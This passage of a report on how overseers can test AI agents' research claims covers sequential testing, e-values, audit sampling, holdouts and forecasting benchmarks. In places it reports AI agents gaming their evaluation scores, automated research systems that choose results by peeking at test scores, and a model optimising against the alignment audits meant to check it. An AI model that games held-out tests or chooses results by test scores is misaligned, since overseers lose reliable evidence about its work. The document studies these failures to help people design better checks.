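Their formulas for unequal errors, applied to the limits of 2.5% and 20%, reduce the number of trials by an average of about 63% if the new method is no better and 37% if it is five points better. The comparison that needed 1,250 trials per arm would then take an average of about 460 in the first case and 780 in the second. An unlucky test can still run past the fixed sample size, because Wald's rule has no maximum. The calculation also assumes that the true effect is either zero or exactly the size in the plan.

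Sequential tests detect larger effects sooner. *YEAST* (2024) compares ten sequential methods in a simulated experiment. They saved between 2% and 14% of the observations for the smallest effect, and between 54% and 82% for an effect four times as large. Planners often guess the effect size badly, which is another reason to test sequentially. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) examines more than 40,000 online experiments of the kind that compare two versions of a web page. The sequential test sometimes needed two or three times as many observations as a fixed test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect, but it was typically much shorter than a fixed test planned with an effect size that was wrong by 30% or 50%.

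Looking at the data early is safe only if the stopping rule allows for it. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a medical trial in which the researchers looked at the data 20 times. Applying an ordinary significance threshold at every look raised the false positive rate to between 13% and 15%, because each look was another chance to get a false positive.

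*E-values* solve this problem without a fixed schedule. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, explains them through gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the *null hypothesis* (here, that the new method is no better than the old) at odds that would be fair if it were true. The e-value is the money the bettor has now. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) formally defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

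Wald's ratio meets this condition. If the new method succeeds 70% of the time, the expected multiplier for one trial is 0.70 × (0.75/0.70) + 0.30 × (0.25/0.30) = 1. The bettor therefore has no expected profit, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 1 in 20. This means a tester can reject the null hypothesis whenever the e-value reaches 20, and the chance of a false positive is at most 5%, however often they check the results.

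The tester can also multiply the e-values from successive experiments if each is valid given the earlier experiments. Fa and Culjak note that POPPER uses e-values this way to combine its attempts to refute a hypothesis.

This freedom can make a real effect harder to detect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, the e-value method detected a real effect 72.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% for a *group sequential* design, which sets stricter thresholds for a planned series of looks. The e-value method did better when the researchers monitored the data continuously. A group sequential design is generally better for an overseer with a fixed calendar of reviews, while e-values suit one who may look at any time or later decide to extend the test.

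### Early stopping when outcomes are slow

Early stopping reduces n, which shortens n/r but not L. In the patient trial in the table, all 100 patients would enrol within ten months, long before the first two-year outcome. Stopping after the first 50 outcomes would give a result after 40 months instead of 45, but would not reduce the number of patients enrolled.

Mukherjee and colleagues give an example with a shorter delay, in which researchers recruit eight patients a month, measure each outcome after a year, and plan a first look at the results after 66 patients. By the time all 66 outcomes are available, another 96 patients have joined the trial. In general, they found that a trial loses at least half of the expected saving in patients if the delay is more than a quarter of the recruitment period, although the average trial still finishes sooner.

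One schizophrenia trial aimed to recruit 220 patients over seven months and measure each patient's outcome after about six. The trial's registration did not include the number of times the researchers planned to analyse the results. With three analyses, the remaining 146 patients would have joined before the outcomes of the first 74 were complete. An ordinary trial with a single analysis would have needed only 214 patients. The sponsor could pause recruitment before each analysis, but then the trial would take longer.

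### False passes among many claims

When a test has a 5% error rate, more than 5% of the claims that pass can be false, because that share also depends on how many of the tested claims are true. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagines 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. A test with 80% power passes 80 of the true claims. It also passes 5% of the 900 false ones, which is 45. So 45 of the 125 claims that pass, or 36%, are false, even though the test worked as designed.

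The 45 false passes include significant results in either direction. If a frozen prediction states the direction, only results on the predicted side should count. This halves the false passes to about 22, though they would still make up about 22% of all passes.

The starting proportion of true claims matters more. If half of the claims are true, about 6% of the passes are false under Colquhoun's original assumptions. If only 1% are true, the figure is 86%. Cheap agents could push science towards the second case by proposing many more ideas without improving their average quality. Weak tests also increase the share of passes that are false. If 10% of 1,000 claims are true and the tests have a power of 20%, 20 true claims and 45 false ones would pass, so 69% of the passes would be false. Colquhoun considers power this low common in published work.

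A second independent test removes most of the false claims. Of the 45 that passed the first test, about 2 would pass again by chance, along with 64 of the 80 true ones, so only about 3% of the claims that pass both tests would be false. Only the 125 claims that passed the first test need the second, so if every test costs the same, the total cost rises by just 12.5%.

The overseer could instead use a single, stricter test for every claim. Colquhoun recommends a threshold of 0.001 for anyone who wants fewer than 5% of their discoveries to be false. In the earlier comparison of two success rates, keeping the power at 80% with this threshold would take 2.2 times as many trials per claim. The stricter test would pass about 80 true claims and one false one. That is 16 more true claims than two rounds of testing would keep, but it would take nearly twice as many trials in total, which may be worthwhile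 if true claims are very valuable.

The calculation for two rounds assumes that false claims pass only by chance. If both tests share a flaw, such as the unsuitable endpoint in the vitamin D example, a false claim may pass both. The second test should use new data and, where possible, a different method.

### When a test is worth its price

A test is worth running if its result could change a decision and the expected gain from better decisions exceeds the cost of the test plus the loss from waiting. Economists call this expected gain the *value of information*.

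Suppose a company is considering a new training method (the figures are again hypothetical). Adopting the method would gain the company $1 million if it works and lose $1 million if it doesn't. The company thinks the method has a 40% chance of working. Without a test, the company should not adopt it, because doing so would lose $200,000 on average.

Now suppose the company can run a test with 80% power and a 5% chance of passing a useless method, and adopts the method only if it passes. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.8 × $1 million − 0.6 × 0.05 × $1 million = $290,000. It should therefore pay for the test if the test and the wait together cost less than $290,000.

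If the method would be useful for only two years, waiting six months for a test loses a quarter of the benefit. This reduces the value of the test by $80,000, to $210,000. A test that took more than two years would be worth nothing for this decision, even if it were free. If the decision is easy to reverse, the company can avoid some of this loss by adopting the method provisionally while the test runs, but this is risky if a bad method could do lasting damage.

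The same test may be useless to an overseer who is already confident. If the company believed the method had a 95% chance of working, it would adopt it without a test. A failed test would lower that chance only to 80%, because a test with 80% power misses a real effect 20% of the time, and the company should still adopt the method at 80%. No result would change the decision, so the test has no value. A test with 99% power could change it, because a failure would lower the chance to about 17%. This test would be worth up to about $38,000 to the company, but would take 2.3 times as many trials.

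The calculation is only as accurate as the initial probability and the estimates of gain and loss. An overseer who is unsure of them can try several plausible values and see whether the answer changes. Often it will not, for instance when a test costs $600 and the decision involves millions.

### When claims arrive faster than tests finish

A test can be worth its price and still not happen because the people or equipment it needs are busy. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) gives a formula for the capacity limit that Ma describes. It defines *verification pressure* as the number of claims arriving per month, multiplied by the effective work needed to check one, divided by the monthly capacity for that work. When this ratio is above 1, the share of claims that get checked is 1 divided by the ratio.

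For example, suppose that 1,000 claims arrive each month, each check takes two days of a specialist's time, and the specialists together have 400 days available each month. The ratio of time needed to time available is 1,000 × 2/400 = 5, so they can check a fifth of the claims. The formula by You and colleagues also accounts for how decisive the evidence is. It counts a check that is half as decisive as taking twice as long, which would raise the ratio to 10 and reduce the share to a tenth. A quick simulation can therefore count as taking longer than a slow proof if its evidence is much less decisive.

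Their model also includes the producers of claims, who divide their effort between being right and looking right. The fewer claims are checked, the more producers gain from looking right. If few enough are checked, their best strategy is to put no effort into being right. This theoretical result assumes people respond only to rewards, so it probably exaggerates what most researchers would do. But the ratio alone leaves out this harm from untested claims.

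People who check research may also become less willing to do it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models reviewers who give more time the more they expect it to contribute to science. When AI makes research easier to produce, weak researchers can more readily submit work as ambitious as that of strong ones, and editors find it harder to direct reviewers to the best papers. Reviewing becomes less rewarding, so reviewers do less of it. In the model, making research easier to produce eventually stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if editors make the best possible decisions. This would not happen if editors could observe quality directly.

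The data Achim cites only partly fit this account. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over that period, so the total accepted did not fall. The clearer problem is growth in submissions, which Elsevier puts at about 20% in 2025 and Springer Nature at more than 30%.

Capacity can also grow. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI could free researchers from routine work and provide better tools for checking. They also give reasons capacity could shrink, such as companies employing fewer researchers or the remaining researchers losing the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. They consider the net effect an open question and propose ways to measure it.

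### Testing the most consequential claims or a random sample

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 claims and can test 60. The overseer should rank the claims by the value of information (the expected gain from testing a claim) divided by the cost of the test. An important claim may rank low because it is so well supported that no test would change the decision.

If a few claims matter far more than the others, testing those with the most at stake prevents much more harm than testing claims at random. For instance, if 60 of 1,000 claims account for 80% of what is at stake, a random sample of 60 would cover only 6% on average.

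The overseer needs a quick way to rank the claims, and even a poor ranking can help. In *Epistemic Throughput*, Lei You (2026) analyses a reader who can skim many records but verify only a few. Verifying at random finds informative records only as often as they occur. Ranking the records first finds more, but the gain grows at most with the square root of the number skimmed per record verified, so skimming four times as many can at most double the gain. In practice the gain may be much smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, few records stand out, and skimming more of them adds little.

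AI may also make the ranking less reliable. Achim cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that more sophisticated writing went with a higher chance of publication among human-written manuscripts, but a lower chance among those written with the help of language models. An overseer who ranked claims by how well their reports were written would now choose badly.

Testing only the top-ranked claims also gives little information about the rest. The 60 most consequential claims may be unusually ambitious, or their authors may have taken special care with them. If authors can predict which claims won't be tested, they have less reason to be careful with those.

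A random audit gives less immediate protection but provides information about all 1,000 claims. If 5% of them were false, the chance of drawing 60 without finding a false one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 60 clean audits show, with roughly 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 5%. The rule of three gives the same bound, since 3/60 is 5%. Up to about 50 of the 1,000 claims could still be false. If three of the 60 are false, the upper bound rises to about 12%.

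These figures assume that each audit gives the right answer. A test with 80% power fails one true claim in five, so 60 such tests would produce about 12 failures even if every claim were true. The overseer must either retest the failures or use much more powerful tests. At 99.9% power, 60 true claims would have a 94% chance of all passing, but comparing success rates of 75% and 70% would take about 4,050 trials per arm instead of 1,250. A reliable audit of 60 claims can therefore take as many trials as testing nearly 200 claims at 80% power.

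Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep a similar record, tracking the share of AI-generated code and analyses that later prove defective, separately for work that received more and less human oversight. This would show whether the oversight affects the defect rate. They expect this to take more effort than the other measures of oversight they suggest to companies.

An overseer can test both the most consequential claims and a random sample of the rest, for example by spending two-thirds of the budget on the first group and one-third on the second. The overseer should draw the random sample after the producers have submitted their claims, so that nobody can know in advance which claims it will include. The overseer should also record the two groups' results separately, because combining them would distort the estimated error rate.

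An audit that finds no errors can still miss a rare but serious one. If one of the 1,000 claims would lead to a disaster, a random sample of 60 has a 94% chance of missing it. The bound doesn't account for how serious an error is, so the overseer has to look for the worst ones deliberately.

The bound also applies only to the system that produced the sampled claims. Suppose an overseer conducts 60 audits in a year, but the developer replaces the underlying model three times, so each version gets 15 audits. Fifteen clean audits of the current version bound its error rate at only about 18%. The older results are relevant to the extent that the versions are similar, which the audits did not test.

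The bound also does not apply to kinds of claim that were never in the sample. If an overseer samples only claims with an outcome within a month, the measured error rate may not hold for slower or untestable claims. The overseer should therefore sample from a complete list of claims and record every sampled claim that could not be tested. Replacing these with easier claims would make the audit look complete even though part of the research had not been checked.

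## Claims that can be tested by computation within days

Claims about machine learning, software and simulations usually take the least time and effort to test, because the tester can produce new outcomes on demand. Setup takes hours, each result is ready when its run ends, and extra outcomes require only more processor time. It is also easy to record a prediction before anyone has seen the outcome, since the outcome doesn't exist until the tester starts the run.

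Suppose an agent claims that its training method makes a small model better at arithmetic. The tester can repeat the training with a new random *seed*, the number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. If the improvement disappears, it was probably luck. Rerunning the original code with the original seed shows only that the code produced the reported numbers. The tester can also use new test questions to check whether the method works only on the questions the agent practised on, and a different dataset or model to check how far the claim extends. Changing the seed takes the least effort but leaves the most unchanged, so a method that works with many seeds may still fail on a new dataset.

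Testers can run a program on new inputs or start a simulation from new conditions. However, running a simulation can only settle claims about the simulated system. If an agent finds a better rule for timing simulated traffic lights, new simulations can confirm it within a day, but only measurements on real roads can show whether it works with real drivers.

### Anthropic's April 2026 study

Two studies from the AI developer Anthropic show how much agents can achieve with quick tests and how well the agents' results carry over to other data and models. Both studies concern alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

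In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale version of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours.

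The outcome measure was the *performance gap recovered*. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour. They worked far more hours than the two researchers, so the scores are not a fair comparison of skill. Several agents succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so when a run takes two hours, trying an idea is often a better use of time than debating it.

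The team then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking code, and adjusted the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code, a weakness that more chat data could not have exposed. The method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

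The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and Anthropic's own training system. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tried there as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs in production. The method needed the untrained model to clearly favour one reply over the other, and on the production data it barely did. The team suspects that it measured these preferences badly, since it only tried asking for a one-letter answer. The method may therefore have failed because of how the team applied it, which is another instance of the Duhem–Quine problem.

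### The August 2026 study and its layers of tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner included more of these tests from the start in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They studied ten ways a model can misbehave, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each type of misbehavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method for reducing the misbehavior, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks before trying again.

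A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so going from 0.6 to 0.9 when the maximum is 1 counts as 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which penalises uneven results. A method that achieves 80% on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 40%, and a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

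Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper and later published it beside the result, and an AI monitor rejected any method whose code differed materially from the description. The agent therefore could not invent its explanation afterwards, as Miao and colleagues' agents did. However, the paper did not have to include a forecast of the score.

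A method could make the model less deceptive by making it less capable, and the public benchmarks could not detect this. The team therefore also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and disqualified any method that clearly lowered a score. These tests also ruled out some of the 30 ideas the team had collected from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed these tests and improved every safety benchmark.

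The check could miss large drops, though, because it disqualified a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 prompts and a score of around 70%, each interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 6 points, in either direction, so a score can drop by about 12 points without failing the check. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten of the reported models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With about 1,300 prompts, the intervals would separate at a drop of five points.

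The third layer was a benchmark whose existence was hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the highest public score also beat the untrained model on this benchmark, so this layer did not overturn any of the main results. But in a simpler version of the experiment, where the agents worked on only one public benchmark, their gains did not carry over to the hidden one.

The next tests were audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the model being tested for up to five turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The agents' methods beat the untrained models for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The audits also showed differences between methods that had looked equally good. In two extra runs, the agents could only use methods that an AI judge rated as novel. These matched or beat the ordinary methods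 on the public benchmarks, but in the audits the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

Finally, the team applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. This supports a broader claim, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% for alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, the audits were no longer an independent test.

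### What it costs to find out whether an idea works

Somebody has to implement an idea before a computer can test it, and this used to be most of the work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, needed true outcomes for 35 unpublished ideas about prompting language models. Expert researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each idea, or about 3,600 hours in total, which is roughly two years of work for one person.

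A good forecast would be valuable at that price. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas to predict which idea in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. The model was right for 77% of 1,585 newer published pairs. On 45 difficult pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. For the unpublished ideas, it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the model can forecast outcomes for unpublished ideas.

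In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), training raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, from 20.1% to 77.1% on the same task. Guessing would give about 50%, so part of this gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form. Researchers can use such forecasts to decide which experiments to run first, which is also the aim of *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026).

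Implementing ideas has become far cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models and human experts design machine learning experiments. In each of eight tasks, the model or expert proposed experiments one after another, and a coding agent ran them on a single processor for up to 40 processor hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score with less than half the computing (an estimated 2.3-fold reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). A series of experiments cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, whose salary accounted for most of the difference. The tasks were chosen to be easy to score, so the cost of other research may not have fallen as much.

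### How much identical experiments differ

Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the results of 1,173 of these experiments. They measured error in *steps*, where one step is the average change in score between consecutive experiments earlier in the same series. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61 steps. To estimate the lowest possible error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds, and found that even a forecaster who knew the true average result of every experiment would have been wrong by 0.21 steps. The best models' error is now about halfway between these two figures. The real limit is somewhat higher than 0.21, because the coding agent can implement the same description in different ways and the repeats did not include that variation.

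This noise also affects comparisons between experiments. If the noise follows a bell curve, an average error of 0.21 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26 steps, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.26, or 0.37. Single runs of two equally good designs would therefore differ by more than 0.7 steps about 5% of the time. Many apparent improvements are smaller than this margin. Running each design nine times and comparing the averages reduces the margin to about 0.25 steps.

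The strongest human experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Agents may not think to do this, so an overseer should ask for repeated runs of the baseline before anyone fixes a threshold.

Picking the best of many noisy results makes the problem worse. In the August study, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that the researchers had worked on. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above their true quality. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Retesting the winning method on new data removes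 the bias.

### When a holdout stops being blind

A holdout is blind only as long as the researcher learns nothing about it. In the April study, the agents could submit answers to the same test questions as often as they liked and see their score each time, so the score of 0.97 may be too high. The mathematics and code scores are better evidence, because the agents had not developed the two methods on those tasks.

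Scores can reveal a lot about a holdout's answers. If an agent submits 150 sets of random answers to a holdout of 200 yes-or-no questions, the best set will typically score about 59%. If the agent then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote across all 150, the combined answers will score about 75% on these questions, but still only 50% on new ones. Researchers who keep each change that raises the score and drop the others do much the same thing more slowly, even if they don't intend to cheat.

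In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which limits how much each query reveals about the holdout data. The researcher sends each query, such as the accuracy of a model, to a program that calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training-set answer, which the researcher could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with a little random noise added. With a threshold of 4 points, the program returns 81% for a model that scores 81% in training and 80% on the holdout. For a model that scores 90% and 80%, it returns a figure close to 80%, and the researcher can see that the model has fitted quirks of the training data.

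The program also adds noise to the threshold so that no single example in the holdout has much influence on the answers, which keeps them accurate for new data. Each warning uses up part of a fixed budget, and once the budget is gone the researcher needs a new holdout. Queries that do not trigger a warning use almost none of the budget, so one holdout can answer a very large number of them. However, the answers are less exact, and the holdout must be fairly large.

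Where new test questions are easy to produce, it is simpler to write some and use them once. The August study did something similar with its Petri audits. The team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a clean test of that method, but the Petri results had played no part in the choice. Some agents in both studies tried to game their scores. In the April study, a cap on submissions prevented this only when it was set at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

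### Systems that select results by test score

Some automated systems use up the holdout without reporting it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a project and write the paper. Both generate several candidate experiments and use a language model to choose which one to pursue or report.

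The researchers took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing that candidate as often as before. The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%. It chose the candidate with the best test score but the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from zero. Agent Laboratory changed less, choosing the candidate with the best training and validation scores in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%.

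The bias came from the selection step. Neither system trained its models on the test data, so a search for ordinary leakage would have found nothing. These are 2025 systems, and newer ones may behave differently. An overseer can avoid the problem by withholding the test data until the system has committed to one result.

Another response would be to apply stricter automatic checks before the final test. An experiment by Chen and colleagues on scheduling and vehicle rules gives some reason to doubt that this would help. In scheduling, their small language model's advantage over random proposals was not significantly larger with the strict checker than with the weak one. In the vehicle task, its advantage fell from 0.10 with the weak checker to 0.06 with the strict one.

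The strict checker included a stress test, which sometimes rejected good proposals. In one vehicle trial, it removed a rule that would have scored 0.52 on new data, and the replacement scored zero. Passing a strict filter is therefore not a substitute for scoring well on new data. A checker also can't select a good rule that nobody has proposed. When the researchers later added the random proposals to the model's own, the scheduling results improved significantly, but the vehicle results did not. The language model had only 0.5 billion parameters, so a capable research agent might give different results.

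### Benchmarks that measure something else

More seeds and questions reduce random error, but they do not help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. In the August study, some of the evidence about power seeking came from choices in text-based adventure games. A model that stops seeking power in these games may have become less inclined to seek it elsewhere, or may only have learned how to play them. Even the hidden benchmark for power seeking used other games from the same collection. The audits were a better test because they used new scenarios, but one Claude model served as both auditor and judge, and it might miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe all their evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in real use. Whether such results can show that a deployed system is safe is a separate question.

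Often no ready-made benchmark exists. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of their tasks, so the models had to decide how to measure progress. This roughly halved how efficiently two Claude models used compute, although with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The older model usually built its test from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. An overseer should therefore check how an agent measured success before paying for more runs of the same test.

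### Claims about training at frontier scale

Computation becomes expensive when a single outcome requires training a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time. A TasteVal run uses 40 processor hours, which cost about $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. At the same rate, a hypothetical training run on 10,000 processors for 60 days would cost $36 million. Comparing two training methods with three seeds each would require six such runs, which would cost $216 million and take about a year if done one after another.

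The limit is less severe for claims about the later stages of training. Claude Sonnet 5 could test more than 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because the expensive part of training was already complete. However, only the developer has access to such a model. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on these because each test would require many long runs.

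Developers can predict the results of the largest runs by extrapolating from smaller ones. *Scaling laws* are formulas that predict a model's final *loss*, a measure of its prediction error, from its size and the amount of training data. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) points out that fitting these formulas requires a series of completed runs. They are also less useful for testing a claim that a new method will still help at a much larger scale, because its advantage may shrink or disappear. The April study's failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 shows why success on small models is not enough to support such a claim.

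A team could also predict the result of a run that a developer already plans, which adds almost nothing to the cost. Before training begins, the team would register a range for the final loss or for the score on a new benchmark. This usually gives only one outcome, and the team has to rely on the developer to report it.

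## Claims that can be tested on results other people produce

An overseer who forecasts a training run that a developer has already planned gets the outcome almost free, because the developer pays for the run. Many claims outside computing can also be tested on results that someone else pays to produce. Some of these results appear regularly: weather stations report every hour, markets set prices every day, health agencies count infections every week, statistical offices publish unemployment figures every month, and researchers post new papers all the time. Other results already exist, but the laboratory that holds them has not published them, so they can serve as a blinded holdout.

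In both cases the tester spends almost nothing on each outcome, and the expense is mainly in writing the questions, recording the forecasts and scoring them. Saving time is harder, because the tester no longer controls how fast outcomes arrive. Suppose a claim about unemployment needs 30 independent outcomes. One country's monthly figures would take two and a half years to supply them. Adding 29 more countries shortens the test by less than a factor of 30, because economies tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between countries is 0.3, a month of figures from all 30 provides about as much information as three independent outcomes, so the test still takes about ten months.

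Agencies also revise their figures. The count of flu cases for a given week grows as late reports come in, and first estimates of economic growth often change months later. Researchers therefore have to specify in a frozen prediction which release will be used to score it.

### Live forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems predict real events. *ForecastBench* (2024) sets out the central rule that every question must still be open when a forecaster answers it, so forecasters can't recall or look up the outcome. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia, and half from "market" questions, which the institute takes from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket. A new system gets a preliminary score on dataset questions after about ten days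 and a place on the main leaderboard after 50 days.

The human standard is a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They led in 2024 and were still ahead in a later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, where the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time.

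A non-significant difference does not prove that the two are equal. The comparison also relies on superforecasters' forecasts from 2024, which the institute extrapolates to newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. The institute acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. AI systems have also beaten people competing at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. That result does not depend on the 2024 forecasts, though a single season's result could be due to luck.

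ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price along with each market question, so an entrant can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares each entrant with a forecaster who does only that. By 11 August, 527 forecasters had entered, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the copier. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the copier by more than chance would explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

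The same baseline matters when an overseer tests a research claim. An agent that correctly predicts next month's flu cases may only have repeated what the health agency already expected. The overseer should credit the agent's claim only if its forecast is more accurate than the best one publicly available when the agent finalized its forecast.

Most research claims also differ in form from ordinary forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but treats its ability to answer conditional ones ("if this policy passes, what happens to crime?") as unproven. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Causal claims are harder still, because a forecast based on official statistics can succeed without showing what caused the outcome,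 as in the vitamin D example.

### Published stock predictors on later data

Finance researchers have found many company characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well. Each paper gives a formula and uses price data up to a certain date, so anyone can test the claim by applying the formula to later prices.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 published predictors of stock returns on later data. They compared returns in three periods: the one the original researchers had studied, the time between the end of that data and publication, and the time after publication. Compared with the first period, average returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

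In the second period, few investors knew about the predictors, so most of the 26% drop probably comes from researchers having picked formulas that fitted the old data by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on that effect, since some traders may have heard of the results early. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them, which moved prices and shrank the advantage.

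An overseer can look for signs that a result came from fitting noise. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tried to predict which strategies' return relative to risk would fall the most after the original data ended. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in this loss, and the loss grew by five percentage points with each later year of publication. The number of operations used to calculate the signal also helped predict the loss, as one would expect if more complicated formulas give researchers more ways to fit noise.

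For a single predictor, such a test can take decades. Suppose a strategy's average yearly return is half the standard deviation of its yearly returns. To detect it with 80% power, the average must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which takes (2.80/0.5)², or about 31, years of data. McLean and Pontiff found a clear decline because they averaged across 97 predictors. Their result is good evidence about published predictors as a group, but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

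The third period shows that publishing a claim about people can change the outcome, a problem that rarely arises in a laboratory. For example, a forecast of a severe epidemic may lead people to stay at home, and the forecast then fails. A team can avoid this by publishing only the hash of its prediction and revealing the text after the outcome, but nobody can act on the prediction in the meantime.

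### Backdated and prospective tests

McLean and Pontiff ran their test after the fact, but the formulas were fixed before the later prices existed, so their inventors could not have fitted them to those prices. By contrast, a language model asked to forecast last year's events may have been trained on the answers, and a web search may return pages written after the events.

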